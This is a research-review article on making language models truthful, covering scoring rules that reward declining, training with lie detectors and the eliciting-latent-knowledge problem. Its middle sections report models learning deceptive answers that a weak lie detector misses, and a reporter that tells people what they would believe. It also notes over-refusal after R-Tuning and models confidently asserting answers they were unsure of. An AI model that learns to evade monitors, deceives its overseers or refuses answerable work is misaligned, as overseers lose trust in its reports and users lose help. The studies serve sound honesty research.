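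A truth classifier could help with this even without information about the birthday. A calibrated classifier scores every date at 1/365. "I don't know" asserts nothing false about the birthday, so it scores 1. Reweighting by Bayes' rule would then raise the probability of declining from 10% to about 98%. But this works only if the classifier's scores are low when it has no information, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented places.

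### A score that makes declining worthwhile

Most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, although its grading guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

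They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, the expected score for giving it is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. Adding ct to both sides gives c > t, so answering is better than declining exactly when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

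For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the model should decline. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds and would reward the 70% answer.)

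Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is 90% sure of 60 answers and 40% sure of the other 40, and its confidence is accurate. If it answers everything, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If it declines the 40 doubtful questions, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong. Under all-or-nothing grading, answering everything scores higher, by 70 points to 54. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, declining the doubtful questions scores higher, by 36 points to −20.

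Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. If tests hid the penalty for wrong answers, models that guess more often would win on some tests and lose on others, and developers would argue about which penalty was fair. A single model could do well at every threshold if each test stated its own, because the model could adapt its answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add such instructions to established benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while many others reward guessing.

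The rule rewards accurate confidence but doesn't make a model's confidence accurate. At t = 0.75, a model that is 90% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time will keep answering and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Kalai and colleagues also don't measure how much hallucination the usual grading causes. Training the same model with and without credit for declining to answer is a more direct test.

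### Training with three rewards

In *TruthRL*, researchers at Meta and two American universities ran such a test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on factual questions with known answers. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-valued reward, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for either declining or answering wrongly.

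During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the training method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the group contains only refusals and wrong answers, the two-valued reward gives all of them −1, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The three-valued reward gives refusals 0, which is above the average for such a group, so they become more probable. When the group also contains correct answers, refusals become less probable if more answers are right than wrong, because the average is then above zero. Whether the model learns to decline a question therefore depends on how often it answers that question correctly.

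The researchers trained on one question set, CRAG, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives Llama's averages over all four, with and without retrieved documents. The share of questions Llama declined is 100% minus the sum of the other two columns.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
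| No documents, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Documents, two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Documents, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model trained with the two-valued reward gave the most correct answers and almost never declined to answer. Without documents, this reward raised the share of wrong answers by 10 points, which supports the claim by Kalai and colleagues that such grading teaches models to guess. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model with the three-valued reward declined 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong, while some of the other models got nearly all of them wrong.

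The main score in *TruthRL* is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The three-valued version was trained with this score as its reward, so some advantage is unsurprising. But the result doesn't depend much on that choice. With documents, the three-valued version scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the reward for a right one. With the penalty of 3 for t = 0.75, though, its average score would be −12, worse than declining every question, because only about 70% of the answers it gives are right.

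These experiments computed the reward from known answers. A learned truth classifier could replace those answers, but its mistakes would affect which questions the generator learned to decline.

### The cost of declining too often

A model that declines too readily withholds answers it could have given correctly. *TruthRL* tested this by varying the reward for declining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If declining earns r and an answer has probability c of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when c − (1 − c) > r, or c > (1 + r)/2. A reward of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a threshold of 75%. The last two columns below show scores on CRAG with 1 or 3 points subtracted for each wrong answer.

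| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points but also reduced right answers by 6.1 points. The paper concludes that 0 gives the best balance, which is true if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the more cautious model is better. Developers of a medical assistant and a quiz game could therefore reasonably choose different rewards.

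Training a model to decline some questions can also make it decline others that it could answer. The researchers compared their method with R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to every question it failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Llama got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-valued reward got 84.6% right and declined 2.7%. R-Tuning apparently taught Llama a general habit of declining, whereas the three-valued reward doesn't favour declining questions the model usually gets right. Prasad and colleagues had a related problem with Gemma's retractions, and had to reward them less than corrections.

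### How often current models are wrong

Published error rates vary greatly with what is counted. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and found that 0.8% of claims were wrong but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error.

Laboratories also tend to test on unusually hard material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Newer versions aren't always more accurate. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores*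 (2026) reports that OpenAI found more factual errors in the update than in the version from three weeks earlier on all six of its measures, though fewer than in the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Anthropic's documents show the trade-off between answering and declining more directly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Two months earlier, Anthropic had found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A model may therefore have information about its own uncertainty and still answer.

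*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card, gives exact figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model correctly answered 70.2% of the hard factual questions in SimpleQA Verified. On a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it was wrong 12.1% of the time and answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time, which leaves about a third of the questions answered correctly.

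AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, allows comparisons between laboratories. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answered wrongly or declined to answer. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals would have a rate of 50%. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. A model's knowledge is separate from its skill at declining to answer when it doesn't know. Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of the models tested but, according to *Behold Mythos!*, ranked only 15th at avoiding hallucination.

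By November 2026 the best rate was far lower. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 of the benchmark. The model also led the overall index, which runs from −100 to +100, with a score of 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). If the index is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and the hallucination rate is still defined as before, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 56% of the questions right and 2% wrong, and declined the other 42%.

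## Does training on the detector's verdict produce honesty or undetected falsehood?

Training on the detector's verdict can produce either. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label training data. The trained model gave deceptive answers 8% of the time when the detector was sensitive, and 93% of the time when the detector was less sensitive but the training was otherwise the same.

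### How the score can rise while truth falls

A classifier's error rates are measured on the answers in its test set, but training a generator on its score changes which answers the generator writes. Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are true and the classifier scores them at 0.9. Another 39% are false and score 0.1. The last 1% are also false but score 0.95. The classifier misjudges only one answer in a hundred, so it looks accurate. Best-of-n selection then gives the following results.

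| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 37% |

The score keeps rising, but the chance of a true answer peaks early and then falls. Among 100 answers, there is usually at least one false answer that the detector misjudges as true, and it always gets the highest score. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

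Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments in which a "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels, optimised generators against these imperfect copies, and checked the results with the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

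R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the size of the imperfect reward model and the amount of data behind it. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It is back to zero when d is about 7.4, so the generator is then no better than before training. In these experiments, larger generators gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

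More labelled data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the average gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of labelled comparisons between two answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The fraction p measures how often a labelled answer is relevant to a new prompt. With p = 0.1 and 1,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3 and the limit is 3.3σ. Increasing K above 5.3 can't raise this limit, and with a real classifier it may do harm. A million comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.9σ.

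The formula assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution, but a statement is usually either true or false, so a developer couldn't apply it directly to a truth score. Aouad and colleagues still found the same general pattern in an experiment, where they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a generator, which they name as a next step.

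### A lie detector that helps with labelling

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, did train generators. They first had language models write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the background facts include that an app recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

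An answer counts as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it. The generator is always given these facts, so the experiment tests whether it reports them, not whether it knows facts about the world.

The detector was a logistic probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the rest. With the threshold set to catch more than 99% of lies, it also flagged over 10% of truthful answers as lies. Cundy and Gleave varied the threshold to see how the detector's true positive rate affected the final model.

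They used the detector only to label which answer in each pair was better. The labellers were simulated and came in two kinds. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if nothing warns them, while expensive labellers recognise lies and reject them. Any answer that the detector flags goes to an expensive labeller. Cundy and Gleave represented this with three rewards:

- Undetected lie: 2
- Truthful answer: 1
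- Detected lie: −1

The rewards determine how often the labels favour the lie in a pair:

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

For an undetected lie this is e²/(e² + e), or 73%. For a detected lie it is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e), or 12%. The paper's text gives 5% for detected lies, but that would require a reward of about −2. A follow-up study with the same rewards gives the correct figure of 12%.

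A reward model then learned from these preferences, and the generator learned from the reward model, so it never received the detector's score directly. Prasad and colleagues instead used their probes as the reward and found that the probes were still useful after training.

### When does lying pay?

Suppose that the detector caught every lie with the same probability p, independently of what the lie was. A lie would earn −1 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so its average reward would be

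−p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

Telling the truth always earns 1. A lie earns 2 − 3p on average, where p is the probability that the detector catches it, so lying earns less than telling the truth when p > 1/3. At p = 0.2 the average is 1.4, and at p = 0.8 it is −0.4. By this calculation, a detector could miss more than half of all lies and still make honesty the better policy.

But a fixed detector always gives the same verdict on the same answer to the same question, so it doesn't catch lies at random. Suppose a question has ten possible lies and the detector flags eight of them. A generator that picks among the ten at random gets an average reward of −0.4, while one that writes only the two unflagged lies gets 2 every time, twice the reward for the truth. The detector still has a true positive rate of 80% on the original ten lies, but it catches none of the lies the second generator writes.

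The best possible reward therefore goes to an undetected lie unless the detector catches every lie the generator could write. Even above the threshold of 1/3, whether training leads to honesty depends on whether the generator finds the undetected lies and learns to favour them.

A sensitive detector makes training less likely to produce undetected falsehood because it leaves few undetected lies in the training data. Cundy and Gleave used 58,500 pairs for preference learning. A detector with a true positive rate of 60% would miss about 23,400 of the lies, compared with about 585 at 99%. With so few examples, the reward model may never learn that undetected lies receive higher rewards. Consistent with this, when the reward model learned from exact rewards instead of noisy preferences, the detector had to be more sensitive before the generator became honest.

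They doubt that this is the whole explanation. When the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%. The generator's rate of deception rose much more, from about 25% to about 90%.

A developer could avoid relying on a predictable detector by having expensive labellers check answers at random, but this can take too many checks when lies are rare. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies, and a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Training this detector and reviewing everything it flags takes 18,000 expensive labels. The same number of random checks would cover only 15% of the answers, so the average reward for a lie would be 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, which is more than the reward for the truth. (The paper prints 1.475, but its formula gives 1.55.)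 With the detector, the average reward for a lie would be −0.4, as long as the generator doesn't learn which lies go undetected.

### Which models became honest?

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is a form of on-policy reinforcement learning, so the generator learns from its own answers. DPO, which Tian and colleagues used for biographies, is off-policy, so the generator learns only from the fixed pairs in the dataset. GPT-4o judged whether the final answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

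| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave deceptive answers about 22% of the time, often in examples where the background facts included someone forcing the assistant to lie. GRPO training against a sensitive detector therefore made the model more honest, while training against a weak one made it much less honest. The change was abrupt, with GRPO models giving deceptive answers over 85% of the time when the detector's true positive rate was below about 70%. Models with 1 and 3 billion parameters also had low rates of deception when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

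The deception rate of DPO models stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as the detector got weaker. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference from GRPO to exploration, since GRPO gives the generator direct feedback on many of its own answers, whereas DPO gives it one fixed pair per question. A model that simply reproduced the labels at a true positive rate of 82% would lie about 23% of the time (0.18 × 73% + 0.82 × 12%), so the DPO result of 15% shows no sign that the model had learned to exploit the detector.

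In general, off-policy training can still lead to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for R(d) also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. DPO tends to produce somewhat less capable models than on-policy methods, so a developer may have to give up some performance for DPO's relative safety.

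With GRPO, the rate of deception also depended on the strength of the KL penalty, β. When the detector's true positive rate was around 70%, models gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time at β below 0.05, but deception fell steeply as Cundy and Gleave raised β. At a true positive rate of about 91%, β made much less difference. With DPO, it had no clear effect.

This is consistent with the 2022 experiments, where a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in gold reward, because those experiments compared generators at the same KL divergence, and a stronger penalty normally reduces that divergence. The penalty favours honesty only when the reference model is honest, as it mostly was here. Cundy and Gleave question whether developers of the most advanced models could use a penalty this strong, since reasoning models tend to be trained with weaker ones.

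They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data, off-policy training, and a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted, honest model. They also recommend checking the final model with a monitor that was not used in training. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, similarly found on a coding task that strong enough KL and detector penalties can produce honest models.

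### Do larger models stay honest?

A larger model could make this kind of training either safer or riskier. Its activations may separate lies from truth more clearly, which would improve the detector, but a larger reward model may also learn more from the few undetected lies in the data. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, tested this on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near 0.15, so that models of every size could change by about the same amount.

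At a true positive rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Qwen showed a similar but noisier trend. For Llama, the decline was statistically robust at true positive rates of at least 80%, even excluding the largest model, which the researchers had the resources to train only once at each setting.

The detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, yet a third of a model's answers could be undetected lies. One reason is that the 99% refers to lies in the dataset, not those the trained model writes. Another is that the researchers measured the final models with a more lenient threshold, which counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 0.999. In the 2025 study, that threshold caught about 80% of the lies in the dataset, so some of the "undetected" lies would have been flagged at the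 threshold used for labelling.

Better detection probably explains only part of the improvement with size. Before this training, the judge rated around 80% of the smallest models' answers deceptive, compared with under 20% for the largest. Small models often made up details that contradicted the background facts or had no basis in them. The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, so a more honest reference model gives a more honest result.

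Hollinsworth and colleagues examined this with a regression on how deceptive the reference model was and how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies to the truth. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly in 12 of 14 groups of experiments. At true positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, but the greater honesty of larger reference models apparently offset this. The researchers call the analysis suggestive because they didn't vary the two factors independently.

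The new study also suggests that the 2025 figures were too low for some models. Its judge had stricter instructions and could label an answer truthful, deceptive or ambiguous. On 200 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 70% detector, the deception rate was 57.5% under the old instructions and 74.0% under the new ones. A person labelled the 33 answers on which the two judges disagreed, without seeing their verdicts, and agreed with the new judge on 28.

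### Can developers do without the expensive labellers?

Both studies tested a cheaper version that automatically rejects every flagged answer, so expensive labellers are needed only for the detector's training data. But a truthful answer that the detector flags by mistake also gets a reward of −1, so false positives distort the language model's training data instead of merely wasting a reviewer's time.

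In preliminary tests, Cundy and Gleave found that this version worked about as well as the original at true positive rates of 80% to 90%, but that deception rose again above 90%, where false positives became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't reproduce that rise. In their tests, undetected deception stayed at roughly 10% to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, about the same as with expensive labellers. It was similar in a test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama in which the detector wrongly flagged about half of the truthful answers.

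They don't know why so many false positives did so little harm. One possibility they mention is that clearly honest answers still received more reward on average than doubtful ones. They recommend that developers use the cheaper version only when the false positive rate is low.

### Detectors trained on other data

In all the results so far except that last test, the detector was trained on the same kind of conversations as the generator. A developer may have no labelled lies for a new task and so need a detector trained on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried detectors trained on two other datasets. MASK contains about 1,000 examples in which the instructions pressure a model to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts has 612 simple statements such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy". The table gives the share of honest DolusChat answers that each detector wrongly flagged when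 it caught 90% of the lies.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

Suppose Qwen gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are lies. The original detector would flag 900 lies and 171 honest answers. A detector trained on MASK would also flag 900 lies, but with them between 3,870 and 6,030 honest answers. The expensive labellers would then have to read about half of the answers or more, and most of those they read would be honest.

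The final models were about as honest with these detectors as with the original one, particularly at high true positive rates and for larger models. The main drawback was therefore more review rather than more deception. But the comparison depends on knowing what share of DolusChat lies each detector caught. A developer without labelled lies from the new task couldn't measure that share, and might unknowingly choose a threshold that misses too many lies.

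A mismatch can occur even within one dataset. DolusChat's answers come from other language models, and a detector trained on them did badly on Llama's own answers. At high true positive rates, it wrongly flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely fixed this. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to start by matching the detector's training data to the generator's.

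### How realistic are these detection rates?

The researchers list several limits of their tests. They didn't study reasoning models or check whether training affected the models' other abilities. Every pair contained one truthful and one deceptive answer, whereas real preference data mostly compare answers that differ in other ways. The KL divergence of 0.15 may be smaller than in very aggressive training. The lies were always recognisable from the conversation, so another language model could have found them without access to activations.

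Another problem is that most of the lies were written on instruction. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama write its own answers, they usually got the deceptive ones by asking it to deceive, but a small minority came without any such request. The detector separated the requested lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its usual threshold it flagged only 9% of the unrequested lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter model.

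The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the unrequested lies were subtle. Some of them disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answers did, so labelling them as lies may be debatable.

*Did you lie?* points to a similar weakness in different detectors. Three detectors each had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that were told to deceive, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on models that had learned to deceive through training, where 0.50 is guessing. Training may not be the only cause, since two of the detectors also did badly when researchers merely instructed models to show one of the same behaviours.

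Detectors this weak would leave lying better rewarded than honesty, even under the favourable assumption that they catch lies at random. At a detection rate of 9%, the average reward for a lie would be 2 − 3 × 0.09 = 1.73, compared with 1 for the truth.

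## What if the people who label the statements are wrong?

The lie-detector experiments had fairly reliable labels because each conversation contained the facts that a lie would contradict. Labelling claims about the world is harder. People may be confident and wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's three labellers, for example, all rejected a claim about sunshine in Lima that is true in winter. People may also be unable to check a statement, perhaps because it is about the results of a plan too complicated for them to follow. Or a statement such as "France is hexagonal" may have no agreed truth value, and more facts about France wouldn't end the disagreement.

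### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, that labels can fail even when every one of them is correct. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them.

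Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering, so the missing information should be in its activations.

The obvious way to get it out is to add a second head, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would supply the answers in simple cases where they can tell what happened. The reporter is a truth classifier that reads activations, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit the labels:

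- A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into an answer.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

| Case | Camera shows | Diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond | In the room | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Empty pedestal | Gone | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering | Someone taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens | Gone | No | No |
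| Undetectable tampering | Diamond | Gone | No | Yes |

The training data can include only cases like the first three, because nobody can reliably label the last. The two reporters give identical answers on those cases, so their losses are the same however many such examples are added. Which reporter training produces depends on other things, such as which is simpler for the network to learn. That may favour the human simulator, since a good predictor probably needs a model of human behaviour anyway and the reporter could reuse it. A language model trained on human writing has a lot of information about what people believe.

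Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a chatbot that is trained on questions with known answers and then asked whether it is now completely honest. An honest chatbot will say yes, but so will one that gives whatever answer it calculates the questioner is most likely to believe.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails. Their argument therefore shows that correct labels don't guarantee a direct translator, but it leaves open how often training produces a human simulator, which is an empirical question.

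### What mistaken labels add

Mistaken labels make things worse because they break the tie between the two reporters, and training then favours the human simulator, which repeats the mistakes. Suppose people label 10,000 cases, a trick fools them in 50, and each reporter gives its preferred answer a probability of 99%. The human simulator matches every label, including the wrong ones, so its average loss is 0.01. The direct translator has the same loss on 9,950 cases but a loss of 4.6 on each of the other 50, which raises its average to 0.033.

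This happens only if the errors are systematic. If the labellers had instead pressed the wrong button 50 times at random, neither reporter could have predicted those errors, and they would have hurt both equally. A few shared misconceptions can therefore do more damage than a larger number of careless errors. Agreement between labellers is also only weak evidence that the labels are right, because people who share a misconception will agree about it.

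Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce such errors. A second AI system could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people withdraw labels they aren't sure of. Developers could recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. They could also use methods that learn from less data. If 10,000 examples are enough, people can check each one carefully, and an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave no errors. These measures are sensible, but removing the errors would only make a truthful reporter fit the labels as well as one that predicts what people would say.

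Breaking the tie in the other direction requires correct labels for cases that an ordinary observer would get wrong. One idea is to have a person plan the tampering and then label the result. Say the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the planner exploits number 9. An observer who thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and believes the diamond is safe, but the planner labels it "gone". A reporter that simulates the observer now gets a higher loss than a direct translator. But a reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100 weaknesses would match the planner's labels too. That reporter would still fail on a trick that no person could understand.

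The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another strategy, which uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides its theft. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by responding to any hidden difference between the worlds, not just the diamond's location.

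### Do easy cases transfer to hard ones?

A classifier trained on easy cases may also work on hard ones, but experiments have had mixed results, which Kordi, Nayak and colleagues review in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that easy training data could be almost as good as hard data for improving performance on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found in the same year that models trained to answer easy questions didn't necessarily improve on harder ones, but that reward models could. A truth classifier is more like a reward model, because it scores answers instead of producing them.

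Kordi and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from relying on people's opinions of what is difficult. They estimated difficulty from the published results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

p(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0, and a 27% chance if β = 2. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other groups.

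Most of the benefit went to groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest questions did well on the neighbouring groups, but their performance dropped quickly in the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made a model worse. How hard a question was for models also had little to do with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. This is awkward for the vault proposal, where "easy" means easy for people to check.

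Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which may explain some of their pessimism. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that when Qwen models were trained on the simpler instances of multi-step tasks such as planning, every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the harder instances. Reinforcement learning with GRPO helped most.

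Neither experiment involved a truth classifier. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe only on number comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, which is impressive for such different material, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

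Transfer is less reliable when the answer depends on what the listener believes. Ying and colleagues' factual probes failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model gives a false answer to please the user. Training on every kind of example together solved this. Transfer between factual statements and sycophancy was also much better in base models than in chat models, so post-training seems to have separated the two. A developer who trains a probe only on easy facts could therefore miss a chat model's sycophantic lies.

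Better scores on any of these tests wouldn't distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of a well-informed person. Researchers can measure accuracy on hard questions only if somebody knows the answers, and such a simulator would give those answers too, so it would transfer just as well. A more informative experiment would train only on questions that typical labellers get right and test on questions they get wrong, such as popular misconceptions. Success would rule out a simulator of the typical labeller, but not a simulator of an expert.

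### Consistency instead of labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search as a way to look for truth without human labels. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that this method's probes mostly detected the word "not". The original version writes out a yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). Training pushes the probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them near 0. The final probability of "yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so scores of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give 0.85. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would fit these constraints. If so, the probe would find what the model represents as true, even where people believe something else.

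Burns and colleagues tested their method, which uses no labels in its loss, on ten datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension and common sense. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a logistic probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so they used labels to choose the end that gave the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to settle this without labels in principle.

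In one experiment, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model's behaviour. UnifiedQA's accuracy may therefore have fallen because the format was unfamiliar. If so, the experiment is better evidence that the probe works despite an unfamiliar format than that it works despite false answers.

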